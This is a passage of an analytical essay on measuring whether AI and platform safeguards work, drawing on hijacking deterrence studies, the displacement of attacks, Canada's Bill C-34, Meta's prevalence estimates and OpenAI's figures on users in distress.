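Even if OpenAI had included its earlier quarterly totals, they would be hard to compare with later ones because it loosened its criteria at some point before February 2026. A rise since that change could come entirely from the looser criteria. The next totals will also be hard to compare. Constantin reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Referrals could then fall because the feature calms users down, or because it cuts them off before they reveal a plan that would have justified a referral.

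OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. The company has promised anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data", but has not promised a breakdown of referrals by country or a count of bans. Because OpenAI will pick the examples, they will have the same weakness as its two news stories.

### Canada's bill

In June 2026, the Canadian government responded with the Safe Social Media Act (House of Commons of Canada, *Bill C-34*, 2026), which would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate social media and chatbots. If a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, a regulated chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people.

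The bill would require a company to tell the Commission what criteria, "if any", it uses to decide when to notify police. The company would also have to disclose how many notifications it made, which agencies received them and in what circumstances. The bill wouldn't require companies to notify police, and a company with no criteria could apparently comply by reporting that it had none.

This would fill some of the gaps in OpenAI's October statement. Companies would normally publish the number of notifications and the names of the agencies in a safety plan, but they would have to withhold anything that could prejudice a criminal investigation. The circumstances of each notification would go only to the Commission, and the bill bars companies from revealing them to the public or to researchers who get access to company data. That protects suspects and police work, but it also prevents outsiders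 from checking whether a company is reporting the right people.

Even the Commission would get little evidence of whether referrals work. The bill requires companies to assess how effectively they prevent harmful answers and harmful behaviour by the chatbot, but doesn't require them to assess how well police notifications work. The safety plans also can't contain personal information, so the Commission couldn't use them to match a referral to a police file and find out how the case ended.

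Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* objects that the bill doesn't define a suitable crisis service, and that the term could presumably include the national police. The lack of a definition is a weakness, but the crisis clause requires the chatbot to direct the user to a service. It doesn't require the company to send the conversation anywhere. The clause might also have made no difference in Tumbler Ridge. If the shooter presented her scenarios as fiction, as *Mother Jones* alleges, software designed to detect a stated intention to kill might not have found one.

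British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill, although it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). The bill then went to the House of Commons heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November (Geist, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026). By December 5, only one day of public testimony remained, and the committee was due to consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The minister responsible, Marc Miller, cited Tumbler Ridge before the committee and said he was open to amendments, but the main disputes are about a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and the definition of online hate.

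## Airport metal detectors and hijackings: deterrence and displacement

Reviewing one attacker's file, however carefully, can't show whether a program makes attacks less common. To estimate that, an evaluator needs counts of attacks from before and after the program began. Aircraft hijacking is one of the few security problems with a reliable count, because airlines almost always know when one of their planes has been hijacked.

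Between 1968 and 1972, there were 124 hijackings of American airliners, including failed attempts. From January 5, 1973, the US government required airlines to screen all passengers and their hand luggage for weapons. There was one hijacking that year and ten more by September 1976.

### Estimating what would have happened without screening

Interrupted time series analysis estimates what would have happened without a change. An analyst fits a trend to the counts from before the change, projects it forward and compares the projection with the actual counts. In this invented example, two countries install metal detectors after four quarters of data.

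| | Hijackings per quarter before | Projected after | Actual after | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 10, 12, 14, 16 | 18, 20, 22, 24 | 8, 9, 7, 8 | 52 fewer |
| Country B | 16, 14, 12, 10 | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 8, 6, 4, 2 | None |

Comparing only the year before metal detectors with the year after would be misleading. Hijackings fell by 20 in country A and by 32 in country B, but they were already falling at that rate in country B before it installed detectors.

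The method assumes that the old trend would have continued, which is harder to believe the further ahead one projects. Country B's trend reaches zero in the next quarter and can't go any lower. The method also assumes that nothing else changed at the same time.

In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, William Landes (1978) used US data up to the end of 1972 to estimate how the number of hijackings depended on hijackers' chances of being caught and imprisoned, the length of their sentences, and other factors such as the number of flights. He then estimated that without screening, and with the chance of capture still at its 1972 level, there would have been 41 to 60 more hijackings from 1973 to September 1976 than the 11 that took place, although his summary gives the upper figure as 67.

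On February 15, 1973, six weeks after screening began, the United States and Cuba agreed to extradite or punish hijackers. Cuba had been the main destination for American hijackers, and quarterly data can't cleanly separate the effects of two changes so close together. Landes therefore considered an extreme case in which the treaty caused the entire increase in hijackers' chances of capture once a hijacking was under way. His cost figures for that case imply that screening still prevented about 21 to 41 hijackings. The treaty probably contributed less than this case assumes, because only 25% of hijackers in 1972 were trying to reach Cuba, down from 96% in 1969.

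Hijackings fell outside the United States too, from 174 in 1968–72 to 56 in the following years, so hijacking might also have been a fad that was ending anyway. But the annual rate fell by roughly 60% abroad and by almost 90% for American airliners, which suggests that American measures made a difference. The gap may understate their effect if foreign airports were also tightening security. Landes also found that American rates of capture and punishment didn't predict the number of hijackings abroad, as they might have if both had followed a worldwide fad.

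A later study, *Testing a rational choice model*, also found that people were less likely to attempt hijackings after airports introduced metal detectors and put police at checkpoints. The evidence that screening reduced hijackings is therefore fairly strong.

Landes estimated how many hijackings screening deterred, so he could also calculate the cost of deterring each one. It was between $3.24 million and $9.25 million in 1974 dollars, excluding the cost of passengers' time. An AI company that knows only how many accounts it banned can calculate its cost per ban but not per fraud prevented.

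### Attackers who switch methods

A would-be hijacker who can't get a gun past a metal detector may give up or attack something else. Enders and Sandler's *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993) looked for this displacement in quarterly data on transnational terrorism (attacks involving more than one country) from 1968 to 1988.

Earlier studies had mostly analysed one kind of attack at a time. Enders and Sandler used vector autoregression, which models several time series together, with each depending on the recent past of all of them. They added a variable for each policy that switched on when the policy began, and estimated how much each kind of attack then rose or fell. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking rose. According to *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, a University of Alabama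 article about Enders's work, kidnappings and other complex attacks replaced hijackings one for one.

The two economists explain this with a simple theory of choice in *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99* (2001). A terrorist group has limited money and people, and it divides them among different kinds of attack according to the resources each requires and what it achieves. If a government makes hijacking harder, kidnapping becomes easier by comparison. If the government freezes the group's money, the group can afford fewer attacks of every kind.

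This doesn't contradict Landes, who mostly counted a different kind of offender. Until 1972 the typical American hijacker wanted to get to Cuba, and others wanted a ransom and a parachute. Someone trying to get to Cuba has little reason to kidnap a diplomat instead, but a political group seeking publicity has many ways to get it. Displacement is therefore more likely when offenders can get what they want in several ways. Online scammers are more like the political group, because there are many ways to get money.

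Displacement can reduce or cancel the benefit of a safeguard that works as intended. Suppose screening prevents 20 hijackings a year, and the groups responsible carry out 12 kidnappings and assassinations instead. Attacks fall by eight, but if the average hijacking kills one person and the average replacement kills two, deaths rise by four.

Stronger security at American embassies may have had a similar effect. Enders and Sandler found that it reduced attacks on the buildings, which had usually injured nobody, but that assassinations of embassy staff elsewhere increased. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that there may have been fewer recorded incidents but more harm to people.

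Displacement isn't automatic, though. Enders and Sandler (2005), in *Distribution of Transnational Terrorism Among Countries by Income Classes and Geography*, found no general shift of terrorism into poorer countries after September 11, 2001, although many people had expected rich countries' new security measures to cause one. Attacks that killed or injured Americans did move towards low-income countries, and attacks also shifted towards the Middle East and Asia. Enders and Sandler wrote that homeland security had "secured America, but not necessarily Americans". Their data covered only about two years after September 11, during which the United States invaded Afghanistan and Iraq, so the wars may explain these shifts better than airport security does.

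### Seven studies out of 20,000

*The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006) is a systematic review commissioned by the Campbell Collaboration, a research network that publishes such reviews of social policies. It found more than 20,000 publications on terrorism, of which 354 seemed from their titles or summaries to be related to evaluation. On closer inspection, 80 appeared to include at least a minimal evaluation, and 21 tested whether a measure was linked to an outcome.

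Only ten studies used a moderately rigorous method, such as an interrupted time series or a comparison between places with and without the measure. The reviewers set aside three medical studies, on smallpox, nerve agents and anthrax, which left seven. None of the seven was a randomised experiment, so requiring randomisation would have excluded them all.

The seven studies contained 86 separate findings, which the reviewers grouped by type of measure.

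| Measure | Average change in attacks per period | Statistically distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Airport screening: effect on hijackings | 6.3 fewer | Yes |
| Airport screening: effect on other attacks | 6.8 more | Yes |
| Fortifying embassies and protecting diplomats | 0.5 fewer | No |
| Harsher punishment for hijackers | No average (one study) | No |
| UN resolutions against terrorism | No average | Only for one that also supported metal detectors |
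| Military retaliation, short term | 15.3 more | Yes |
| Political changes, such as the end of the Cold War | 6.2 more | Narrowly not |

These averages are rough. A "period" was usually three months, but one study used months and another used years. Most of the studies drew on the same chronology of attacks, compiled from news reports, and Enders and Sandler co-wrote three of the seven. The two rows on airport screening therefore come largely from repeated analyses of one change in 1973, and agreement among those analyses is weaker evidence than agreement among seven independent tests would be.

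Lum and colleagues also averaged all the findings on screening and found a fall of about one attack per period, too small to distinguish from zero. They describe the benefits and harms as cancelling each other out. But the average doesn't measure the change in the total number of attacks, because it combines findings about different kinds of attack, and some of the categories overlap. A bombing that kills someone, for example, can count both as a bombing and as a fatal attack. We therefore can't tell from this average whether terrorism as a whole fell or rose after 1973.

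Airport screening looks more successful when judged only by its effect on hijackings. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime prevention measures, rates it "Promising" because it reduced them. The website also mentions the possible displacement and warns that data from 1968 to 1996 may not apply to today's airports.

The Campbell review was last revised in 2009, with only minor changes to the wording. More recent reviews of related programs have found similar gaps. In *Counter-radicalisation case management interventions* (2025), Lewis and Marsden reviewed 47 studies of programs that assess people at risk of violent extremism and plan support for them. They found good evidence about how to run these programs, but no robust evaluations of whether the programs work. In another 2025 review, *Non-criminal justice interventions for countering cognitive and behavioural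 radicalisation amongst children*, they advise governments to build evaluation into a program's design.

### What one AI company can see

When an AI company bans a scammer, his activity on its service stops. An interrupted time series of the company's own data would show a large effect whether he had stopped scamming, moved to a competitor or gone back to writing his messages by hand.

OpenAI's threat reports show that some banned users carry on, but not how many. "Stop News", a Russian influence operation that OpenAI disrupted in 2024, came back with new accounts. According to OpenAI's October 2025 report, the operators asked ChatGPT for far fewer images than before and concentrated on text, including scripts for short news videos. They also had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed to be for other companies' video generators. OpenAI found the operation's videos on YouTube and TikTok but couldn't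 confirm which tools had made them.

The drop in images in OpenAI's records could reflect deterrence, or the operators may have just changed format. There is some outside support for deterrence, because the French agency VIGINUM, which tracks foreign interference online, also concluded that the operation's use of AI images had "fallen drastically" since OpenAI and Meta exposed it. However, the operators were publishing AI-generated video by then.

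Another operator used both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In 2024 OpenAI disrupted an influence operation it called "A2Z", and in 2025 it connected the same operator to an operation that Anthropic had exposed. OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic had published the details. The operator may have moved because of OpenAI's ban, or it may have been using both companies' models all along. To find out, the companies would have to compare when the operator opened each account and how heavily it used each model before and after the ban.

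Some misuse moves to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, where no company can monitor the conversations or ban the user. According to OpenAI's February 2026 report, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement who tried to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi also described influence operations that ran the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen on local machines.

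Enders and Sandler's theory suggests that fewer banned users will switch to running their own models if switching is harder or more expensive. Running a capable model locally takes hardware and some skill, which an operation with hundreds of staff can provide but a lone scammer may not have. As open-weight models become better and easier to run, each ban will probably prevent less harm, but the company's count of bans won't show this.

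### Using other companies' signals

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a scam network that WhatsApp was better placed to see than OpenAI. WhatsApp gave OpenAI a lead about the network, probably based around Poipet, Cambodia, that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate the police. OpenAI banned the accounts, made it harder for the operators to return, and passed information to other companies and the authorities. OpenAI doesn't know how much money the victims lost and doesn't report whether the scams continued.

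WhatsApp might be able to tell whether OpenAI's ban reduced the scams, because scammers have to contact their victims whichever AI model they use, including one on their own computer. WhatsApp could count how many users reported the network's messages in the weeks before and after the ban. If the reports stayed level, the scammers had probably found another way to write their messages. If the reports fell, that would be some evidence that the ban reduced the scams themselves. But if WhatsApp closed the network's accounts in the same week, nobody could tell which company's action had reduced the reports, just as Landes couldn't fully separate the effect of screening from that of the treaty with Cuba. Reports might also fall because the scammers moved to Telegram, which this network was already using.

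AI companies could look for displacement between their services by matching phone numbers and payment details. In a hypothetical example, OpenAI bans 1,000 scammers and a competitor finds 300 of them among its own users. Of these, 200 had accounts there before the ban, and 100 opened one in the following month. If 20 of every 1,000 similar scammers who are not banned open an account there in a typical month, the ban led about 80 to do so. The companies would also need to check whether the 200 with existing accounts used them more after the ban.

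The result would be a minimum, because matching would miss scammers who change their phone numbers and payment details. If companies share identities, one company's mistake could also cut innocent people off from several services. Having an independent body do the matching, as with police records, would reduce that risk.

### Introducing a safeguard in stages

A company can get better evidence if it plans the evaluation before it introduces a safeguard. Suppose it has a new system for blocking scam messages and wants to use it in 20 countries. It could choose ten at random to get the system in January and give it to the other ten in April. Until April, the second group would show what happens without the system, including the effects of any change common to all 20 countries, such as a new model or a holiday shopping season.

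Displacement can distort this comparison too. Suppose each group of countries would have 100 reported scams a month without the new system. After January, reports fall to 70 in the first group. But some scammers disguise their location to get around the system and start targeting people in the second group, where reports rise to 110. The difference between the groups is 40, although the total has fallen by only 20. A company that looked only at the difference would report twice the real benefit, because it would add the 10 extra reports in the second group to the benefit instead of subtracting them.

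The company should therefore track the total as well as the difference, and group countries that the same scammers are likely to target. It could also stage the safeguard by type of account, for example covering a random half of new accounts first. That would be easier to organise, but displacement would be a bigger problem, because a scammer whose first account doesn't work can open another.

In either version, the outcome should be measured with data from outside the safeguard, such as victims' complaints to banks or reports on messaging services. The number of blocked messages is a poor measure, since it would rise in the first group just because the system was running there. This design suits frequent harms but not planned killings, which are so rare that even a very effective safeguard would probably make no visible difference between the two groups in three months.

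### Tracking the return of banned users

A company can also follow what happens after each ban. OpenAI reports that large scam centres often try to start again after being disrupted, with changes meant to avoid detection. The shooter in Tumbler Ridge had a second account that OpenAI missed. For every user it bans for serious misuse, a company could record whether the person returns within 90 days, how long the new account lasts and how much misuse occurs on it.

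The amount of misuse matters more than the number of people who return. In an invented example, a company bans 100 scam operations that each contacted 50 people a day through its service. Forty come back, but because they keep losing their accounts, they each contact only 25 people a day. Scam contacts through the service fall from 5,000 a day to 1,000, a drop of 80%. The real benefit is at most 80%, because some of the operations may be contacting other people through a competitor's model.

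A low return rate can also mean that the company has become worse at recognising returning users, so it should also measure what share of them it recognises, using the random-sample check described in the Tumbler Ridge case.

A company can combine the two designs. If it has developed a new way to keep banned users out, it can ban everyone it normally would, apply the new method to a random half of them at first, and compare how much misuse each half commits over the next three months.

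### The objection to withholding protection

The obvious objection to a staged introduction is that it leaves the second group unprotected at first. If the new system works, some people in that group will lose their savings between January and April because of the country they live in, and nobody will have asked them whether they wanted to take part.

Safeguards often arrive in stages, as they did in American aviation security. In 1970 airlines began screening passengers who fitted a profile of a typical hijacker, and later that year air marshals started flying on selected flights. There were about 1,200 marshals at their peak, far too few for every plane. Airlines didn't start screening all passengers until 1973. For more than two years, some travellers had more protection than others, but the authorities hadn't set up a random comparison to measure how much the protection helped. If a company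 can't introduce a safeguard everywhere at once, choosing the order by lottery needn't delay the overall rollout, and is arguably fairer than starting with the most profitable market.

This reply works only if the company cannot protect everyone sooner. A company that could protect everyone in January but waits until April to get better data is withholding protection, and needs a stronger justification. It might have one if the safeguard is unproven and could do harm, for example by blocking thousands of legitimate businesses, because then the first group to receive it also takes a risk. The company should decide in advance which results would make it end the experiment early, either to extend the safeguard to everyone or to switch it off. It should still not run such experiments on credible threats to kill.

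Lum and colleagues note that counterterrorism agencies are less willing than police forces to run experiments, but that police forces were once reluctant too. Some forces eventually agreed to test different responses to domestic violence, where a wrong decision can also leave somebody in danger.

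## Prevalence estimates at Facebook and ChatGPT

A staged rollout can show whether one new safeguard works. A company can estimate how much misuse gets past all its safeguards together by examining a random sample of all activity on its service. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published such estimates for years. OpenAI published some about users in distress in October 2025.

### How Meta estimates prevalence

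Meta samples content views, has reviewers label what each view showed, and reports the share that broke its rules, called prevalence. If 18 to 20 of every 10,000 views showed forbidden nudity, prevalence is 0.18% to 0.20%. According to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), at least two people label every sampled item, and a third person breaks ties.

Meta samples views rather than posts, so a post that a million people see is a million times as likely to enter the sample as one that a single person sees. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) compares this to testing the air for pollution, where regulators measure the concentration people breathe.

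The number of posts a company removes can stay level while its service gets worse. Suppose a company removes 10,000 threatening posts a month, and 50 of 100,000 sampled views show a threat. Then people start using new slang that its software doesn't recognise. The company still removes 10,000 posts a month, but 150 of the next 100,000 sampled views show a threat. The tripling in prevalence appears in the sample but not in the removal count.

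Meta's figures on hate speech show how misleading the other measures can be. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) reports that the "proactive rate" for hate speech, the share of removed posts that software found before any user reported them, had risen from 23.6% to over 97%. But Facebook's researchers estimated that the company acted on only 3% to 5% of hate speech, according to documents leaked by former employee Frances Haugen and described in Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram*. Both figures can be right, because the proactive rate doesn't count hate speech that Facebook never removed. If users write 1,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 40, of which software found 39 first, the proactive rate is 97.5% and recall is 4%.

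Meta acknowledged that the proactive rate doesn't show what the company misses, and called prevalence its most important metric. In the last quarter of 2021, it estimated that hate speech made up 0.02% to 0.03% of views on Facebook. This figure is compatible with the leaked estimate if most of the posts Facebook left up had few viewers.

Meta published no prevalence figure that quarter for child sexual exploitation, one of the worst harms. It reported only how much of this content it acted on, which was 19.8 million pieces on Facebook alone.

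An AI company would also have to decide what to sample. Sampling views is less useful for a chatbot because usually only one person sees a conversation, but a scam message written in that conversation may reach thousands of people. The company could sample conversations to estimate how common violations are, and separately estimate how many people each violation affected.

### Why a small percentage is easy to get wrong

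When violations are rare, a few labelling mistakes can swamp the real cases. With p for the true prevalence, r for the share of violating views that reviewers recognise, and f for the share of harmless views they wrongly label as violating:

measured prevalence = p × r + (1 − p) × f

If the true prevalence (p) is 0.05%, and a reviewer catches 90% of real cases (r) and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else (f), the measured prevalence is about 0.145%, nearly three times the true figure. A second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes, and reviewers trained on the same guidelines may make some of the same ones.

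Meta's estimate of the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and a change in labelling seems to be the cause. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to better training for reviewers and changes in how they work. Meta could test this explanation by having the retrained reviewers relabel the previous quarter's sample. If their labels also gave a prevalence of about 0.10% for that quarter, the actual prevalence hadn't changed.

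On the same page, Meta announced that it would use AI tools to help measure prevalence, beginning with its next reports. The next figures, in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), show nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the drop to large language models that closed gaps in its enforcement, which is plausible. But if similar models remove the content and label the samples, both may miss the same images. Measured prevalence would then fall without users seeing any less nudity. To rule this out, Meta could have people label part of each sample without seeing the AI's label.

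Even when prevalence is measured perfectly, it depends on more than the company's own work. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose by about 0.05 percentage points on both services over the same months, which Meta attributes to events in the world. Prevalence can also fall because people view more harmless content. If they watch twice as many harmless videos and the same number of violent ones, the prevalence of violence falls by about half, even though nobody is better protected.

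A global average can also hide a local failure. If a country accounts for 1% of views and has ten times the average prevalence, fixing the problem there would lower the global figure by only about 9%. A group of outside experts suggested that Facebook publish prevalence for particular parts of the world, according to Meta's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019).

The choice of denominator also matters for mistaken removals. Meta reported in March 2026 that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced in a quarter. It later put its enforcement precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one enforcement action in 11 or 12 was a mistake. The first figure looks far better only because it divides the mistakes by hundreds of billions of posts, most of which nobody would have considered removing. If users produced 200 billion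 posts, an error rate of 0.1% would still mean 200 million mistaken removals.

### What EY checked, and what EU audits add

Meta hired the accounting firm EY to examine its figures for the last quarter of 2021. EY concluded that Meta had suitable controls over the process and had calculated the figures fairly "in all material respects". Such an examination helps protect against lost data, calculation errors and secretly altered figures.

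EY gave no opinion on Meta's policies or on whether Meta's reviewers had labelled content correctly. It also did not check the appendix in which Meta describes its sampling. If reviewers had found 100 cases of bullying in a sample where independent experts would have found 300, EY could have reached the same conclusion.

An auditor could fill this gap by having independent reviewers relabel everything Meta's reviewers marked as violating and a random sample of what they passed. The second group matters more because it would contain violations Meta missed.

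The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of Facebook and Instagram, as it does of ChatGPT. Meta decided what EY would examine, but Article 37 of the Act sets out what these auditors must cover. They judge whether the company has met its legal duties, which include assessing serious risks from its service, such as harm to children, and taking effective measures against them. Auditors can demand data and explanations. The company must eventually publish the audit, and if the auditors' opinion isn't fully positive, it has a month to set out how it will respond to their recommendations.

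Each company chooses its own auditor, who should ask for evidence that a safeguard reduced a risk before calling it "effective". But the Act doesn't require companies to estimate prevalence, so a company can pass the audit without anyone learning what share of conversations involve a scam or a threat.

### One teenager in eight

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook who later returned as a consultant, helped create a survey that asked Instagram users about bad experiences in the previous seven days. About 238,000 people took part in 2021. Among users under 16, 13% had received unwanted sexual advances that week, according to The Record. Particle.news' *Meta Presses Key Witness Over Teen Harm Research*, a summary of trial coverage, reports that about a third of those aged 13 to 15 had witnessed bullying and one in ten had been bullied.

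Meta estimated that bullying and harassment made up 0.05% to 0.06% of views on Instagram in the last quarter of that year. This is compatible with a third of young teenagers seeing bullying in a week, because Meta's figure is a share of views and the other is a share of people. If bullying were spread evenly across everything users see, a teenager who looked at about 740 items in a week, or a little over 100 a day, would have a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one case. Many teenagers look at far more items than that.

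Meta's comparison with air pollution is useful because a person's dose depends on both the concentration and how much they breathe. According to Meta's internal data, the 1% of New Mexico's teenagers who used Facebook most spent at least 290 minutes a day on it.

Other differences widen the gap. Prevalence averages over users of all ages, and a Meta presentation from June 2023 stated that "teens have worse integrity experiences than adults". It counts only content that breaks Meta's rules, and a reviewer who knows neither student may not recognize a classmate's remark as cruel. Meta's sample covers the parts of its services that together account for more than 90% of views and leaves out the rest, but a sexual advance typically needs to be seen only once, often in a private message.

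The survey also has weaknesses. Teenagers may have counted incidents from more than a week earlier, or disagreed about what an unwanted advance is. Those who had received one that week may also have been more likely to respond. If they were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, a true rate of 7% would show up as 13%. Even 7% would be one young teenager in 14 every week. Meta's lawyers challenged the survey when Béjar testified in 2026 in New Mexico's child safety case against the company. He has since testified in a second trial, brought by a group of states, according to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026).

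Meta argued in its New Mexico trial that it had repeatedly warned parents and teenagers that harmful content gets past its safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026). The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment* (2026) concludes, however, that Meta's enforcement reports, including the prevalence figures, did not adequately disclose the risks to young users. One reason was that the reports were hard to find. The court also relied on testimony from an expert, Nathaniel Lubin, that the reports assess "Meta's own compliance with its own ability to detect problems".

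Lubin's criticism applies better to the proactive rate than to prevalence, since a random sample includes posts that Meta's software never detected. But he was right about the larger point. A teenager deciding whether to join Instagram needs to know how likely someone like her is to be harassed there, and the share of all views that go to posts breaking Meta's rules doesn't measure that.

An AI company could run a similar survey of its own users, asking, for example, whether a chatbot had encouraged them to do something dangerous. But people scammed by someone using the company's chatbot may never have used it themselves, so the company would need to look for them in surveys of the general public.

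### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Counts of flagged cases therefore couldn't have revealed self-harm or distress among users.

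On October 27, 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many users show such signs and claims about how much a recent update had improved ChatGPT's replies to them. The figures below come from *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Fall in poor replies, recent traffic | Fall in poor replies, clinicians' ratings | Good replies in automated test, before and after |
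|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27%, 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77%, 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | about 80% | 42% | 50%, 97% |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older one. The other two comparisons are with the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released in August 2025.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the shares correspond to roughly 560,000 people in the first row and 1.2 million in each of the others. The rows overlap because one person can show several of these signs. The shares can't show whether ChatGPT causes distress, since people in distress use it for the same reasons as everyone else.

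OpenAI warned that small differences in method could change the estimates a lot, and acknowledged in a footnote that its system tolerates some false positives. The formula for labelling errors applies here too, so different true shares can produce the same estimate. If 0.10% of users had suicidal plans, a system that detected 80% of them and wrongly flagged 0.07% of other users would flag 0.15% of all users. If the true share were 0.30%, a system that detected half of those users and wrongly flagged no one would also flag 0.15%. OpenAI doesn't explain whether it corrected for such errors. Georgetown Law (2025) criticised the company for not describing its method in detail or explaining why it measured these problems but not others, such as substance abuse.

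### How much did the replies improve?

OpenAI reported that poor replies in recent traffic fell by 65%, but it did not publish the rates before and after. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If 1.2 million users each had one conversation a week that showed signs of suicidal planning, 42,000 of them would still get a poor reply each week in the first case and 4,200 in the second.

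The three methods also give quite different results. In the automated test for psychosis and mania, poor replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of almost 90%, while the clinicians found a drop of 39%. The different starting points probably don't explain this, because OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had already claimed that GPT-5 produced over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If both claims measured the same thing, the October model should have produced at least 74% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o.

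The choice of test conversations may explain part of the gap. OpenAI built its new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Such tests are good for checking whether known faults have been fixed, but they favour the new model, whose own weak spots may be in cases the tests don't cover. OpenAI states that the error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic.

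The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of their ratings, so two of them would disagree about roughly one reply in four. Some of that agreement is due to chance. Two clinicians rating at random would agree 50% of the time if each rated half of all replies as poor, and 68% of the time if each rated a fifth as poor. In the second case, 74%, the middle of the observed range, would be only slightly better than chance. Random grading errors would tend to make two models look more alike, so the disagreement doesn't mean the improvement is illusory, but it does mean that clinicians have a much less settled definition of a "poor reply" than reviewers have of a "known abuse image".

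### Better replies and better outcomes

*What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that an MIT lab found the newer model significantly better in simulated mental health crises, which supports the claim that replies improved. But simulated patients can't recover or get worse, so the test couldn't measure whether better replies helped people. The tests of ChatGPT with invented teenagers' accounts had the same limitation.

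Grading replies to suicidal users doesn't show whether better replies help, because a user might get a warm, sensible reply with a helpline number and never call it. Finding out requires data on what users did next. OpenAI could publish the share of users who open a helpline link after seeing one, and could invite some of them to answer a short survey a few days later. Helplines could ask callers whether a chatbot had suggested the call. These measures would capture only steps towards an outcome, but they are closer to it than a grade for the reply.

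Hospitals see some of the worst outcomes. In *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, Dolan (2026) describes a study at one large medical centre in which 61% of the "AI psychosis" cases were people having their first episode of psychosis. This suggests who may need the most protection, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's update prevented any cases. To find out, researchers would need to count such cases in the same way at many hospitals before and after the update, and compare them with psychosis cases in which chatbots played no part.

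Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety at OpenAI, argued in a *New York Times* essay, reprinted by DT Next as *Moral hazard*, that the company should report regularly on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter. He objected that OpenAI published its October figures without earlier ones for comparison, so readers couldn't tell whether things were getting better. Two weeks before those figures came out, OpenAI's chief executive had announced that the company had mitigated the mental health problems and would allow erotic content for verified adults. Adler considered the evidence that the problems had been mitigated inadequate.

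Adler pointed to Meta as one of the companies that already report regularly. Meta has since moved from quarterly to half-yearly publication, though it still breaks the figures down by quarter. Regular reports are less useful if the method keeps changing, and OpenAI has warned that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. A company should still replace a bad method, but it can apply the old and new methods to the same sample once, so readers can see how much of any change comes from the method.

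OpenAI's next update, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), appeared in February. It gave a new total of more than 900 million weekly users, described new tests that simulate long conversations, and announced that adults would be able to name a trusted contact for OpenAI to notify. It contained no new estimates of the share of users in distress. In October 2026, OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, according to Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026).

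SB 243, a 2025 California law on companion chatbots, requires operators to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. Operators must also describe how they detect and respond to users' suicidal thoughts, and the state will publish the data.

The count of referrals measures activity, and like a count of bans, it can rise without anyone being safer. In an invented example, two chatbots each have 10,000 suicidal users. One makes 8,000 referrals and reaches 7,000 of its suicidal users. The other makes 50,000, mostly to people who aren't suicidal, and reaches only 4,000 of its own. The second would look more careful in California's data.

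The law requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, so they should have some of the information needed to interpret the count. If California also collected the estimated number of users at risk and the share of them who received a referral, it could tell these two companies apart.

### Harms too rare for an ordinary sample

Random samples work well for bullying, but as noted earlier, a sample of ordinary size will probably contain nobody who is planning violence. It can still put an upper limit on how common such people are. If a share p of users are violators, the chance that a random sample of n users contains none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a simple rule, known as the rule of three:

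95% upper bound ≈ 3 / n

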